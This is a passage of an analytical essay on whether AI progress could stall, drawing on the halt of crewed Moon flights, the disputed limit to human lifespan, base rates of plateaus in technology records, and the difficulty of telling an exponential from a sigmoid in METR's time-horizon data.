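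SpaceX designed its much larger Starship to be fully reusable and to carry at least 100 tonnes. Starship's supporters often cite costs of $100 to $200 per kilogram. To reach $100, a 100-tonne launch would have to cost $10 million. These figures are goals, and they depend on flying both stages many times. In May 2026, Scientific American reported that delays in Starship's development had made its prospects as a lunar lander less certain.

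The mass launched each year has also risen. The world put a few hundred tonnes of payload into orbit in a typical year from the 1970s to the early 2010s, not counting the Shuttle itself. SpaceX alone launched about 1,200 tonnes in 2023, roughly four-fifths of the world total. Most of that was satellites for Starlink, the company's internet service. Uncrewed exploration also continued after crewed trips to the Moon stopped. Voyager 1, launched in 1977, is now more than 25 billion kilometres from Earth, about 60,000 times as far as the Artemis II crew went.

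Spaceflight has therefore advanced on cost and mass but not on crewed distance, though this contrast is mostly recent. Launch costs did not clearly fall between the Saturn V and the Shuttle's last flight in 2011, so for almost 40 years spaceflight stalled on cost too. Scientific American still called the cost of launching large satellites "sky-high" in 2019, two years after SpaceX first reused a booster. Those decades are hard to explain if the Moon plateau was only a matter of picking the wrong metric. Weak demand is a plausible explanation for the stall in cost as well. Governments bought most launches and had little reason to insist on low prices, and costs fell once a company had both commercial customers and its own use for cheap launches.

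### A warning about AI, and a reply

Wade Roush, who wrote the Scientific American article, sees Apollo as the end of an era of rapid change. Charles Lindbergh had dinner with Orville Wright in 1927 and watched Armstrong's launch in 1969, and Roush finds little comparable progress since then outside computing. The more specific warning for AI is that a society can reach a capability at great expense, then give it up because it isn't worth the cost, even if no physical limit stands in the way.

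Slate Star Codex replies that the end of the Moon landings can be explained without technological stagnation, because governments paid for them to beat Russia and stopped once they had. It argues that other technology moves towards what is useful and profitable, and that people have not settled space for the same reason they have not settled Antarctica. The history of Antarctica supports the comparison. After Robert Scott's party left the South Pole in January 1912, nobody stood there again until 1956, and people have lived there continuously since the United States built a research station. The essay also lists many inventions since 1969, but one of the blog's readers fairly objected that such a list shows only that progress continued, not that it kept its earlier pace.

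The reply is persuasive about Apollo specifically. Money and motive disappeared before the flights ended, and flights resumed after both had partly returned. If lost demand caused the stall, the stall is weak evidence about a field such as AI while its funding is growing and customers are paying for its products.

However, growing funding gives little protection against a stall if it can reverse quickly. NASA's share of federal spending almost quadrupled between 1962 and 1966. A forecaster in 1966 could have cited that growth as a reason not to expect a stall, but the share halved within three years and the distance record stopped rising within four. The argument from growing funding would also fail if investment in AI depended on a race between countries or companies rather than on what customers will pay, because a race can end or lose its appeal. It would fail too if each further gain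 in capability multiplied the cost, as each extra kilometre per second multiplies the mass of a rocket, because demand could then keep growing and still fall behind the cost.

Even then, AI would probably not decline as far as crewed travel to the Moon did after Apollo. NASA had to pay for a new rocket every time it sent a crew to the Moon, whereas a company can copy a trained AI model almost for free and run it for as long as customers pay for the electricity and hardware. A loss of funding could stop AI from improving, and the teams that train new models could lose their skills as rocket builders did, but the existing models would remain usable.

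## Human lifespan and the predictions of its limit

People who cite human lifespan as a plateau usually mean the maximum lifespan, the greatest age anyone has verifiably reached. Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 aged 122 years and 164 days, holds the record, and nobody else has verifiably reached 120. Ethel Caterham of the United Kingdom, the oldest living person in December 2026, is 117 and would have to live until February 2032 to take the record.

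Life expectancy, a different metric, is the average age at which a group of newborns would die if death rates at every age stayed as they are now. It has kept rising, from 51.2 years in 1950 to 76.3 in 2023 for women worldwide and from 47.9 to 71.5 for men, according to *Global age-sex-specific all-cause mortality and life expectancy estimates for 204 countries* (2025).

Maximum lifespan is a doubtful example of something that improved quickly and then stalled, because it rose slowly even before 1997. In Sweden, which has unusually long and reliable records, the highest age at death rose from about 101 in the 1860s to about 108 in the 1990s. The usual argument combines the fast rise in life expectancy with the stall in maximum lifespan.

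### Why the record rises so slowly

In 1825 the British actuary Benjamin Gompertz found that the hazard rate of death grows exponentially with age in adults:

Hazard at age x = a × e^(b × x)

Here *a* sets the overall level of the hazard and *b* sets how fast it grows. *Late-life mortality is underestimated because of data errors* (2019) says the hazard doubles about every eight years. In *The Plateau of Human Mortality*, Barbi, Lagona and colleagues (2018) fitted the law to deaths between the ages of 65 and 80 among Italian women born in 1904. The hazard was about 1.5% a year at 65 and grew by 11% with each year. At that pace it would reach 12% at 85 and 33% at 95.

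If the hazard kept growing like this, it would reach about 1.5 a year at 110 (a hazard can exceed 1 because it is a rate, and at a steady 1.5 people would live about eight more months on average). The chance of living from 110 to 122, as Calment did, would then be less than one in a quadrillion.

Most recent studies find instead that the hazard levels off, and that people past 110 have roughly a one-half chance of dying each year. Living from 110 to 122 is then like tossing twelve heads in a row, which has a chance of 1 in 4,096. If N people reach 110, the oldest of them can expect to reach an age of about 110.8 + log₂(N):

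| People who reach 110 | Expected age of the oldest |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 121 |
| 4,000 | 123 |
| 16,000 | 125 |
| 64,000 | 127 |
| 1,000,000 | 131 |

Each doubling in the number of people who reach 110 adds only one year to the expected record lifespan, so medicine can improve a great deal while the record stays the same. A vaccine or a heart drug raises the record only by getting more people to 110. A treatment that helped people past 110 would raise it much more. Cutting their yearly chance of death from 50% to 40% would raise the expected record among 4,000 people from 123 to 127, about as much as multiplying their number by 24.

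The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how surprising it is that nobody has broken Calment's record since 1997. *Probabilistic forecasting of maximum human lifespan by 2100 using Bayesian population projections* (Pearce and Raftery, 2021) cites an estimate that about 3,000 people in countries with reliable records will reach 110 between 2018 and 2042. At the death rate estimated in the paper, the chance that at least one of 3,000 people outlives Calment is about 28%. Fewer people probably reached 110 in those countries between 1997 and 2026, so the record had at least a 70% chance of lasting this long even if human life has no fixed limit. With a fixed limit at 122, the chance would have been 100%. The likelihood ratio in favour of a limit is therefore no more than about 1.4, so 29 years without a new record is weak evidence for a limit.

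### The dispute over a limit of 115

The best-known claim of a fixed limit relied on this kind of stall. Dong, Milholland and Vijg (2016), in *Evidence for a limit to human lifespan*, concluded that natural constraints fix the maximum human lifespan. They studied people who died at 110 or older between 1968 and 2006 in the United States, France, Japan and the United Kingdom. The age of the oldest person to die each year rose quickly from the 1970s to the early 1990s, then levelled off around 1995. They also found that improvements in survival since 1900 were greatest at around age 100 and fell rapidly above it. Albert Einstein College of Medicine's *Maximum Human Lifespan Has Already Been Reached, Einstein Researchers Conclude* (2016) reports that they put the limit at 115 on average, treated Calment as an outlier, and estimated the chance of anyone in the world reaching 125 in a given year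 at less than 1 in 10,000.

Five groups of researchers published rebuttals on a single day in June 2017 (Kwon 2017, *Evidence for Human Lifespan Limit Contested*). Brown, Albers and Ritchie (2017) objected in *Contesting the evidence for limited human lifespan* that Dong and colleagues had chosen 1995 as the turning point by looking at the data and then tested for it on the same data. The data set held 534 people, but the main analysis used only the oldest death in each year, which left 21 data points before the turning point and 12 after it. A straight line that rose throughout the period fitted about as well as a curve that levelled off.

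The result also depended on one woman, Calment. The difference between the two periods was statistically significant (p = 0.02), but not after Brown and colleagues changed her age to a more typical 114 (p = 0.09). If she had been born seven years later and died at the same age in 2004, the decline after 1995 would have been a rise. *The dynamic upper limit of human lifespan* (2017) describes the same weakness in a separate set of records, where a significant decline since 1995 disappears without Calment. The biologist Siegfried Hekimi, another critic, told Time that each year's oldest death is like a throw of a die, and that repeated throws will produce runs of low numbers by chance.

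Dong's team maintained that there is a limit. *"Best-Guess" MRAD Provides Robust Evidence for a Limit to Human Lifespan* (2017) describes a new analysis of data supplied by a critic, in which the maximum reported age at death (MRAD) rose until the mid-1990s and then stayed flat or fell slightly. In the team's reply to the rebuttals, which Medical News Today carried, Vijg pointed to two decades without an increase, but one would usually see such a gap without a limit too. Later ages also count against the figure of 115. Kane Tanaka of Japan was 118 in early 2021, and Caterham is 117 now.

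### Whether death rates level off

The case against a fixed limit depends on the hazard levelling off, so demographers have put much of their effort into testing whether it does. Barbi and colleagues had the best data at the time. Italy's statistics office had traced all 3,836 residents aged 105 or over between 2009 and 2015, and had obtained a death certificate for each one who died. Past 105, the hazard was level at 0.645 a year, which means a 47.5% chance of dying within a year. When the researchers used a model that let the hazard keep rising, they estimated a rise of 1.3% per year of age, too small to distinguish from zero. Between 65 and 80, the rise was 11% per year of age. The hazard past 105 also fell by about 2% with each later year of birth. They concluded that if there is a limit, nobody has reached it yet.

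People younger than 108 contributed about 90% of the observation time in the Italian data, so the study provides little evidence about mortality at 115. In *Human mortality at extreme age*, Belzile, Davison and colleagues (2021) compared the Italian records with French records and an international database of people who had reached 110. After age 108, a constant 49% chance of surviving each further year fitted all three datasets. Belzile and colleagues judged a lifespan limit at or below 130 implausible.

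The death rate can level off at 105 even if people keep ageing and each person's own risk of dying keeps rising. Frail people die earlier, so the survivors at each age are a hardier group than the one before.

Some researchers think the levelling is an illusion caused by bad records, a case made in *Late-life mortality is underestimated because of data errors*. If a few people listed as 110 are really 95, their true hazard is about a third a year, which lowers the apparent death rate of 110-year-olds. Their share of the group also grows with age because the genuine 110-year-olds die faster. The Italian certificates are a good answer to this, and *Regularities in human mortality after age 105* (2021) found no rapid rise in the hazard in any of the populations it covered. But Dang, Camarda and colleagues repeated the Italian analysis on French data in *The question of the human mortality plateau*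 (2023) and wrote that scholars still disagree about whether the levelling exists.

The record itself is also disputed. Zak (2019), in *Evidence That Jeanne Calment Died in 1934—Not 1997*, argues that Calment died at 58 and that her daughter took over her identity. Part of the argument is that Calment's recorded lifespan was more than three years longer than that of Sarah Knauss, then the runner-up. But if half of people past 110 die each year, the longest-lived person in any group has about a one in eight chance of living at least three years longer than the runner-up, so the gap is unusual but believable. Pearce and Raftery consider the evidence against Calment weak, and their results barely changed when they left her out. Without Calment, the record would be 119 years, set by Knauss in 1999 and raised by only ten days when Kane Tanaka died in 2022.

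Pearce and Raftery used the constant hazard to forecast the record. From 1,119 verified deaths past 110 in 13 countries they estimated a hazard of 0.733 a year, or a 48% chance of surviving each year. They combined this with projections of how many people in those countries will reach 110 by 2080, and estimated the chance that someone will reach a given age between 2020 and 2100:

| Age | Chance that someone reaches it by 2100 |
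|---|---|
| 124 | 99.9% |
| 126 | 89% |
| 128 | 44% |
| 130 | 13% |
| 132 | 3% |

A new record is almost certain if the model is right. But these probabilities imply that roughly 300,000 people will reach 110, about a hundred times the estimate for 2018 to 2042. The forecast depends on that increase, and on the risk of death staying level at ages for which there are hardly any data. Even if both assumptions hold, the record will probably rise by only about five years in a century.

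The two sides disagree about whether lifespan has a limit, but they are closer on how long people are likely to live in practice. Beltrán-Sánchez, Austad and Finch (2018), in *Comment on "The plateau of human mortality"*, used the Italian data to show that even with a level hazard, lifespans cannot go much beyond 122 unless medicine changes the rate of ageing. A constant hazard of one half means there is no fixed maximum at 115 or 122, but very few people survive many years at that hazard.

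### Broken ceilings on life expectancy

Experts who predicted a limit to life expectancy did much worse. *Broken limits to life expectancy* (Oeppen and Vaupel, 2002) tracked female life expectancy in whichever country had the highest each year since 1840. It rose almost linearly, by about 2.4 years per decade, from a little over 45 years in Sweden to almost 85 in Japan.

Throughout that climb, experts repeatedly predicted that it was about to end. In 1928 the American statistician Louis Dublin estimated the lowest death rate that each age group could reach, and from these rates he calculated a maximum life expectancy of 64.75 years. The American figure was then about 57. Dublin had no data for New Zealand, where women had already reached 65.93 in 1921. Demographers have since questioned the New Zealand figures, which left out Māori and described a small, selected group of immigrants, but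 American women had also passed Dublin's limit by about 1940. Every limit in Oeppen and Vaupel's collection dated between 1928 and 1990 was too low, and some population passed each one after an average of five years.

Dublin's method still looks reasonable. He relied on the knowledge of the time and explicitly set aside "radical innovations", but antibiotics arrived within two decades. Before 1950, most gains in life expectancy came from fewer deaths among the young, and afterwards more came from longer survival past 65. In 1950, a 65-year-old Japanese woman had less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching 100. By the end of the century, the chance was about 1 in 20. An expert could be right that one source of progress was running out and still be wrong about the total, as happened with other plateaus that forecasters predicted too early.

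S. Jay Olshansky, a public-health researcher at the University of Illinois Chicago, has argued since 1990 that there is a limit on human life expectancy. He and his colleagues wrote that year that life expectancy at age 50 should not exceed 35 more years without a breakthrough in controlling ageing. Japanese women exceeded that limit in 1996. The group also proposed a ceiling of about 85 years for life expectancy at birth. Even the longest-lived countries were still at about 85 or below in 2019, for women and men combined.

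Oeppen and Vaupel forecast that life expectancy in the leading country would reach 100 in about six decades if the linear trend continued. The trend implied about 89.5 years by 2020. Japanese women had a life expectancy of 87.9 that year, the highest among the 24 countries in *Indirect effects of the COVID-19 pandemic*. They had gained roughly three years in two decades, while the trend implied a gain of almost five.

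### Signs of slowing

Some demographers never accepted that life expectancy rises in a straight line. *Will life expectancy increase indefinitely by three months every year?* argues that the pace has always depended on what caused the gains, and that progress against heart disease brought slower gains than earlier progress against infections. In *The slowing pace of life expectancy gains since 1950*, Cardona and Bishai (2018) found that countries where life expectancy was already above 71 gained 4.8 years in the 1950s but only 2.4 in the 2000s.

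Olshansky returned to the question in 2024 with a study of the United States, Hong Kong and the eight countries with the longest-lived populations. Healio (2024) reports that life expectancy in Hong Kong and those eight countries rose by an average of 6.5 years between 1990 and 2019. That is 2.2 years per decade, which is not far below Oeppen and Vaupel's trend for women and equal to their trend for men, although the University of Illinois Chicago's *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing* presents the increase as disappointing. Gains in the most recent decade were smaller in every population studied, which is better evidence of slowing. Scimex's *Our lifespans aren't getting much longer* reports the team's conclusion that unless medicine can slow ageing, no more than about 15% of women and 5% of men are likely to reach 100.

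National life expectancy combines the death rates of people born in very different times. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) instead follows people by year of birth in 23 rich countries. Between the cohorts born in 1900 and 1938, life expectancy in the leading country rose by 0.46 years with each birth year. Had that continued, people born in 1980 would live to 100 on average. The paper uses six methods to forecast the remaining mortality of people born between 1939 and 2000. All six forecast slower gains, of 0.22 to 0.29 years per birth year, with no cohort reaching an average of 100.

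Because forecasters had underestimated longevity so often, the researchers also tested five of the methods on people born between 1919 and 1938, whose lifespans they already knew. Several methods predicted lifespans that were too short. For the leading country, four of the methods had average errors equal to 13% to 79% of the gap between the new forecasts and the old trend, so part of the predicted slowing may reflect the same tendency to underestimate.

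The rest of the slowdown is harder to dismiss, because much of it has already happened. In Switzerland, fewer deaths before the age of five added 0.24 years to life expectancy per birth year in the older cohorts, but only 0.07 in the younger ones. That change accounts for 54% of the slowdown and involves no forecasting, since everyone in the study is past childhood. Child mortality cannot fall below zero, and in rich countries it is already so low that this source of gains is nearly used up. This plateau is predictable, like the one set by the energy of chemical bonds, but it applies to only one source of gains and not to the total.

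The slowdown in life expectancy gains seems to be uneven. Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026), in *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, compared 450 regions of Western Europe between 1992 and 2019. Average gains roughly halved after the mid-2000s, but most of the slowdown came from the regions with the lowest life expectancy. In the tenth of regions with the highest, men's life expectancy rose by 90 days a year in the 1990s and 77 in the 2010s, close to the 81 days of Oeppen and Vaupel's trend for men. Bonnet and colleagues take this as a sign that further progress is possible. But women's gains in the same regions fell further, from 60 days a year in the 1990s to 44 in the 2010s, about half of their long-run trend of 89. Because women live longer than men, their figures are the better guide to what happens near a limit, if there is one.

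### How far lifespan resembles a technology

For generations, people wrongly predicted that life expectancy would plateau, but anyone who predicted in 1997 that the record for the longest human life would plateau has been right for almost three decades. Whether medicine seems to have stalled therefore depends on whether we measure the average lifespan or the longest one.

Lifespan is also partly a biological trait. Engineers could choose the design of every part of the Saturn V, but doctors have to work with the body that evolution produced. Nearly all of the gains so far came from preventing early deaths, and no treatment has been shown to slow ageing in humans. The stalled record is therefore more like the altitude record before crewed rockets than like a technology that reached its limit.

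There is also no known biological limit just above 122. Researchers at the Skolkovo Institute of Science and Technology in Moscow modelled human lifespan if medicine cured every cause of ageing except the random mutations that build up in the body's cells. A typical person would then live for between 146 and 194 years, as Hughes (2026) reports in *We've found the true limit on how long humans can live*. The scenario is hypothetical and the exact numbers deserve little trust, but the model suggests that the limit set by mutations is well above today's record. Steven Austad co-wrote the 2018 comment that lifespans could not go much beyond 122 without such treatments, but in 2000 he had bet Olshansky that someone would live to 150. The two positions are consistent, because the bet depends on a new kind of medicine and the comment is about lifespans without it.

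The human body is a poor guide to where AI will stop, because AI developers can replace the design of their systems. The arithmetic of the age record applies better to AI. Each further step multiplies what is needed, as in the rocket equation, so progress can become very slow even if nothing has reached a limit.

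## How often technologies stall, and for how long

People cite explosives, Moon landings and the longest human life because progress in them stopped. To estimate how often progress stops, a forecaster needs a set of cases that weren't chosen because they had stalled. The closest is a set of eleven performance records that Jeffrey Heninger compiled in 2023 and AI Impacts published. It includes crewed altitude but not explosives or lifespan.

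The records contain 23 periods of progress, which lasted between 5 and 78 years and averaged 20. The 18 plateaus lasted between 5 and 53 years and averaged 21. Half of the plateaus lasted 17 years or less. Only three lasted longer than 40 years: those in crewed altitude, the height of the tallest structure and the span of the longest bridge.

The land speed record, the highest speed anyone has reached in a vehicle on the ground, plateaued for 12 years from 1909, for 24 years from 1939 and for 27 years from 1970. Cars whose engines turned their wheels held the record until 1963, when the first jet car reached 656 km/h. The jet car's record was unofficial at first because the rules required an engine that drove the wheels. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records*, progress sped up from about 3 km/h a year to about 264 km/h a year when jet cars arrived.

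Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature. The record for this temperature rose for 78 years, from 1910 to 1988, the longest period of progress in the collection, and then plateaued for 27 years. Most of the rise came in the last two years of that period, after physicists discovered a family of copper-based ceramics. The plateau ended in 2015 with hydrogen-rich materials that superconduct at higher temperatures, but only under more than a million atmospheres of pressure.

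The longest bridge span grew until 1937, when the Golden Gate Bridge opened with a span of 1,280 metres, and then plateaued for 45 years. A bridge in New York broke the record in 1964, but only by 18 metres. The much longer spans built after the plateau were also suspension bridges, so progress resumed without a new basic design.

Besides the physical, economic and political causes mentioned earlier, Heninger suggests that limits on the size of the system that uses a technology can stop its progress. The idea that progress stops once engineers have perfected a basic design comes from Devendra Sahal, whose 1981 book *Patterns of Technological Innovation* supplied three of the eleven records. Sahal called such a design a "technological guidepost". Its few essential features stay the same while engineers make many small improvements, and progress restarts when someone introduces a new guidepost.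 Land speed and superconductors fit this account well, but bridges don't.

### Turning the collection into a rate

Multiplying the counts by the averages gives about 460 years of progress and 378 years of plateau, so plateaus took up about 45% of all the years. That is the chance of finding a record flat in a year picked at random. But AI capabilities are rising now, so it is more useful to know how often a rising record stops. Eighteen stops in 460 years of progress is a hazard rate of about 3.9% a year. If the hazard is constant, the chance that a rising record stops within t years is:

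1 − e^(−0.039 × t)

This gives 18% for five years and 32% for ten.

A constant hazard is an assumption. Under Lindy's law, the yearly chance of a stop would fall as a trend got older, while under Sahal's account it would rise as engineers got closer to the best version of a design. The sample is also small. Even if the hazard is constant and the stops are independent, 18 stops are compatible with any true rate between about 2.3% and 6.2% a year, or a 21% to 46% chance of a stop within ten years.

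The count also depends on who does the counting, because Heninger found the plateaus by looking at graphs. At least three long flat stretches are missing:

- The superconductor record stood at about 23 kelvin from 1973 to 1986.
- The bridge record stood at 1,991 metres from 1998 until 2022.
- The land speed data end in 1997, the year Andy Green set a record that still stood in 2025, as Baime (2024), in *History’s Fastest Humans on Wheels*, reports.

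Other plateaus arguably shouldn't be counted. Two of the 18 are periods when the energy of particle accelerators kept growing, but more slowly. Four more began between 1939 and 1943, when the Second World War drew engineers and money away from civilian work. Six of the nine records with data for 1943 were flat that year. If the war caused most of those stalls, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to six.

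The estimated rate changes with these choices:

| Version of the count | Stops | Years of progress | Rate per year | Chance within 5 years | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heninger's count | 18 | 460 | 3.9% | 18% | 32% |
| Without the accelerator slowdowns | 16 | 485 | 3.3% | 15% | 28% |
| Also without the four wartime stops | 12 | 485 | 2.5% | 12% | 22% |
| Heninger's count plus the three missing stalls | 21 | 425 | 4.9% | 22% | 39% |

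The shortest plateau in the collection lasted five years, so these figures are too low for a forecaster who would count a two-year pause in AI progress as a stall.

The average length of 21 years is probably too low as well, because at least three plateaus were still going when the data ended. One of these, in crewed altitude, lasted until 2026. Dividing the 378 plateau years by the 15 plateaus that had ended gives a better estimate of about 25 years.

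Stalls may look more common here than they are because of how the records were chosen. Eight of the eleven come from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which looked for technologies that had improved in sudden jumps, and a record that rises in jumps is usually flat in between. Most of the eleven also measure an extreme, such as the tallest structure or the fastest car. Such records rise only when somebody wants to pay for a new extreme, so the technology in everyday use can improve while the record stays flat.

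The count can also depend on what kind of curve one expects. Grace describes this problem for the size of sailing warships. Their history contains eight or eleven sudden jumps, depending on the measure of size, if one assumes that earlier growth should have continued at an exponential or steady pace, but none if one assumes that growth was accelerating along a hyperbola. Whether progress seems to have stalled depends on the expected curve in the same way.

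### The effect of choosing famous cases

These problems are small compared with the effect of choosing cases because they are famous. Suppose that 20 out of 100 technologies stalled for decades, and that writers remember 10 of those, because a long stall after fast progress makes a good story, but only 2 of the other 80. Someone who estimated the stall rate from the 12 remembered technologies would get 83% instead of 20%.

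Famous cases also make stalls seem longer than they usually are. Nobody has landed on the Moon for 54 years, and chemical explosives have improved little for even longer. The typical plateau in Heninger's collection lasted less than 20 years. Other famous cases can make stalls seem less common than they are. People who expect fast AI progress like to cite computer chips and solar panels, which are famous because they kept improving for so long.

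### Larger studies

Studies with larger samples avoid some of these problems, but their results seem to conflict. In *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005), Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis examined 14 technologies in four markets, including computer memory and printers. They found that performance typically stayed flat for long periods, jumped, then stayed flat again, which contradicts the common belief that a technology follows a single S-curve.

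*Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) extended this work to 25 technologies in six markets, with 804 years of data in total. It introduced a model called Step And Wait, which predicts how long a technology will stay flat and how large its next improvement will be. Each prediction combines the technology's own history with the typical pattern among the others. The researchers held back the last five years of each record to test the model. Step And Wait predicted those years better than the standard S-curves or Moore's law, the steady exponential growth first observed in the number of transistors on a chip. Every market had at least one technology that did not follow Moore's law.

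If improvement normally comes in steps, a year or two without any is weak evidence that progress has ended. However, Sood and colleagues measured the performance of the best product on sale, which they note can stay flat because of production constraints, agreements between competitors or regulation. Laboratories may therefore have still been making progress during some of the plateaus.

Economists who study costs have found much steadier trends. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, gathered cost records for 66 technologies, chosen mainly because data were available, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each point in the past, they forecast costs up to 20 years ahead by assuming that the average yearly change over the previous five years would continue. This produced 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs.

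Their model treats the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it moves by a fixed amount plus a random shock, and later years don't cancel the shocks out. If a forecaster estimates the trend from m yearly changes and looks t years ahead, the expected squared error is proportional to:

t + t²/m

The first term comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast, and the second comes from misjudging the trend. With m = 5, a typical error is about five times as large ten years ahead as one year ahead, and about nine times as large 20 years ahead. The actual errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts. Their squares were about twice as large as the simplest version implies, because an unusually good year tended to be followed by another.

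If stalls were very common, forecasts that continued the trend would usually be too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias in such forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than predicted. They accept that trends sometimes break, but conclude that these breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. They also found that faster-falling costs moved less steadily, so forecasts for the fastest-improving technologies need the widest margins of error.

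This is good evidence that technologies don't normally stall soon after a period of progress, but the sample is biased towards that conclusion. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies that showed no clear improvement, including nuclear power, whose costs rose. They judged improvement over the whole record, including years that a forecaster at the time could not have seen, so a technology that improved for ten years and then stood still for twenty might have been dropped. About three-quarters of the remaining technologies are chemicals, and much of the chemical data comes from a book published in 1972, just before the price of oil rose sharply. Many of the records cover only 15 or 20 years, which is too short to contain both a period of progress and a plateau of average length.

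Farmer and Lafond's forecast for solar panels is compatible with the rate of stalls in Heninger's collection. Panel prices had fallen by about 10% a year since 1980, and Farmer and Lafond gave a 5% chance that they would be as high in 2030 as in 2013. At the collection's rate of 3.9% a year, the chance of a stall beginning within those 17 years is about 49%, but a technology that stalls in the twelfth year has still improved a great deal by the seventeenth. For there to be no improvement over the whole period, a stall would have to begin almost immediately and last about 16 years. In Heninger's collection, the chance of that is about 2%.

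Forecasts based on cumulative production and forecasts based on time are both likely to miss an unexpected slowdown in progress. The production-based method uses Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared this method with a simple trend over time and found that, in most cases, the two were wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount.

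*Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020), the broadest study, estimated a rate of improvement for almost every technology with a US patent. It sorted about five million patents into 1,757 fields, but measured performance records existed for only 30 technologies. Among those 30, technologies tended to improve faster if their patents were well connected through citations to many earlier and later inventions. The study used this relationship to estimate rates for all 1,757 fields.

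The average field improves by about 19% a year, but more than 60% of fields improve by less than 12.5%. The estimates range from 1.9% for mechanical hair removal and similar skin treatments to 229% for software that manages computer networks. Only 201 fields improve faster than computer chips, which improve by an estimated 36.5% a year. A reference class of technologies that improve at least as fast as chips would be small and consist mostly of software and telecommunications.

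Singh and colleagues argue that performance grows exponentially in every field over the long term, and that S-curves describe only single components, product generations or companies. They cite research on the machines that print circuits on chips, in which an apparent levelling off did not last. Their estimates can't test this claim, because the method gives each field a single constant rate. A field that improved quickly for 20 years and then stalled for 20 would look like one that improved at a moderate pace throughout.

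### How a field rises while its methods level off

Some of the conflict between these studies arises because they track different things. Sood and colleagues followed individual methods, such as one type of battery or screen, while Singh and colleagues consider the best performance of any method in a field. Each method can level off while the field keeps improving, provided that new methods arrive in time.

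Propeller aircraft almost stopped getting faster after 1939 because the tips of a propeller move faster than the aircraft and waste more and more of the engine's power as they approach the speed of sound. A German propeller plane reached 755 km/h that year, and the record for piston engines rose by only about 3% over the next 30 years. The record for all aircraft more than quadrupled in the same period because jets don't need propellers.

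Jets took years to show their full advantage. They took the airspeed record in 1945, but the pace of progress changed most sharply in 1956, when the British Fairey Delta 2 beat the previous record by about 500 km/h. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* puts that gain at 19 years of progress at the earlier rate. Average growth in the record rose from about 26 km/h a year to about 208. Land speed followed the same pattern. The first jet car did not break clearly from the old trend, but later ones did.

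The airspeed record for crewed jets that take in outside air has not risen since 1976, when the American SR-71 reached about 3,530 km/h, according to Wikipedia's *List of flight airspeed records*. The official rules separate aircraft by engine type, and this plateau applies only to crewed jets. The rocket-powered X-15 had already passed 7,200 km/h in 1967, and an uncrewed NASA aircraft that took in outside air flew at about 11,000 km/h in 2004.

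A field can improve steadily even if each of its methods levels off. Suppose that a new method appears every 20 years and eventually performs four times as well as the best version of the previous one. Performance then doubles every ten years on average. If one method arrives 20 years late, the field plateaus for about 20 years. Predicting a plateau in the whole field therefore requires estimating when the next method will arrive, and the current method's curve contains little information about that.

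### Whether there is a usable base rate

Very different ways of counting give similar answers, which supports using a base rate. Every version of the count in Heninger's collection implies a chance of about 22% to 39% that a rising record will begin a long stall within ten years. Someone who puts the chance for AI at 1% or 90% should have evidence about AI in particular. Farmer and Lafond's results also support learning from other technologies, because one simple model described the forecast errors for products as different as beer and transistors without any information about how people make them.

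However, AI may not belong in the same category as these technologies. A reader of Korzekwa's essay argued that history is a better guide when conditions stay the same, as they did for farming societies over thousands of years. Nobody has experience of building artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, and a lack of experience is part of what makes any technology new. On this view, a base rate taken from bridges and tractors is only an analogy, even though it is expressed as a number.

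This objection is too strong, since every technology in these collections was once new, yet their trends were still partly predictable. A more practical difficulty is that AI has many metrics, which need not stall together. This has already happened in computer hardware. In *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, found that computing speed per dollar was still growing exponentially while growth in memory per dollar was slowing.

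If ten unrelated metrics each had a 3.9% chance of stalling every year, there would be an 86% chance that at least one would stall within five years, and almost no chance that all ten would. A forecaster could therefore nearly always find a stalled metric to support scepticism or a rising one to support optimism. The base rate is usable only if the forecaster chooses the metric in advance. Even then, a figure of 20% to 40% over ten years is a starting point that good evidence about AI itself should be able to change.

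## Predicting when a rising curve will level off

A base rate taken from bridges and tractors uses no information about AI itself. A curve can be fitted to AI's own record instead, but even if progress follows a sigmoid, that record contains very little information about the date of the inflection point or the final level until the inflection point is near.

### Why early data fit both curves

Let K be the sigmoid's ceiling and n the number of doubling times since its inflection point, so that n is negative before that point. The two curves are then:

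Exponential: K × 2^n

Sigmoid: K × 2^n ÷ (1 + 2^n)

With a ceiling of 100, they give these values:

| Doubling times from the inflection point | Exponential | Sigmoid | Sigmoid lower by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 before | 0.098 | 0.098 | 0.1% |
| 5 before | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3% |
| 3 before | 12.5 | 11.1 | 11% |
| 1 before | 50 | 33 | 33% |
| At the inflection point | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| 2 after | 400 | 80 | 80% |

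If a capability doubles every four months, the curves still differ by only 3% when the inflection point is 20 months away.

The percentage in the last column is also the share of its ceiling that the sigmoid has reached, so a forecaster can estimate the ceiling by dividing the latest value by its percentage shortfall from the exponential. A shortfall of 10% implies a ceiling ten times the current value, 5% implies twenty times, and no shortfall implies no ceiling. An error of a few percent in the latest measurement can therefore double the estimated ceiling or remove it.

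### METR's record of time horizons

Most of the dispute about AI's curve concerns one data set, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR introduced its measure, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An AI model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to its results:

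Chance of success on a task that takes people time t = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

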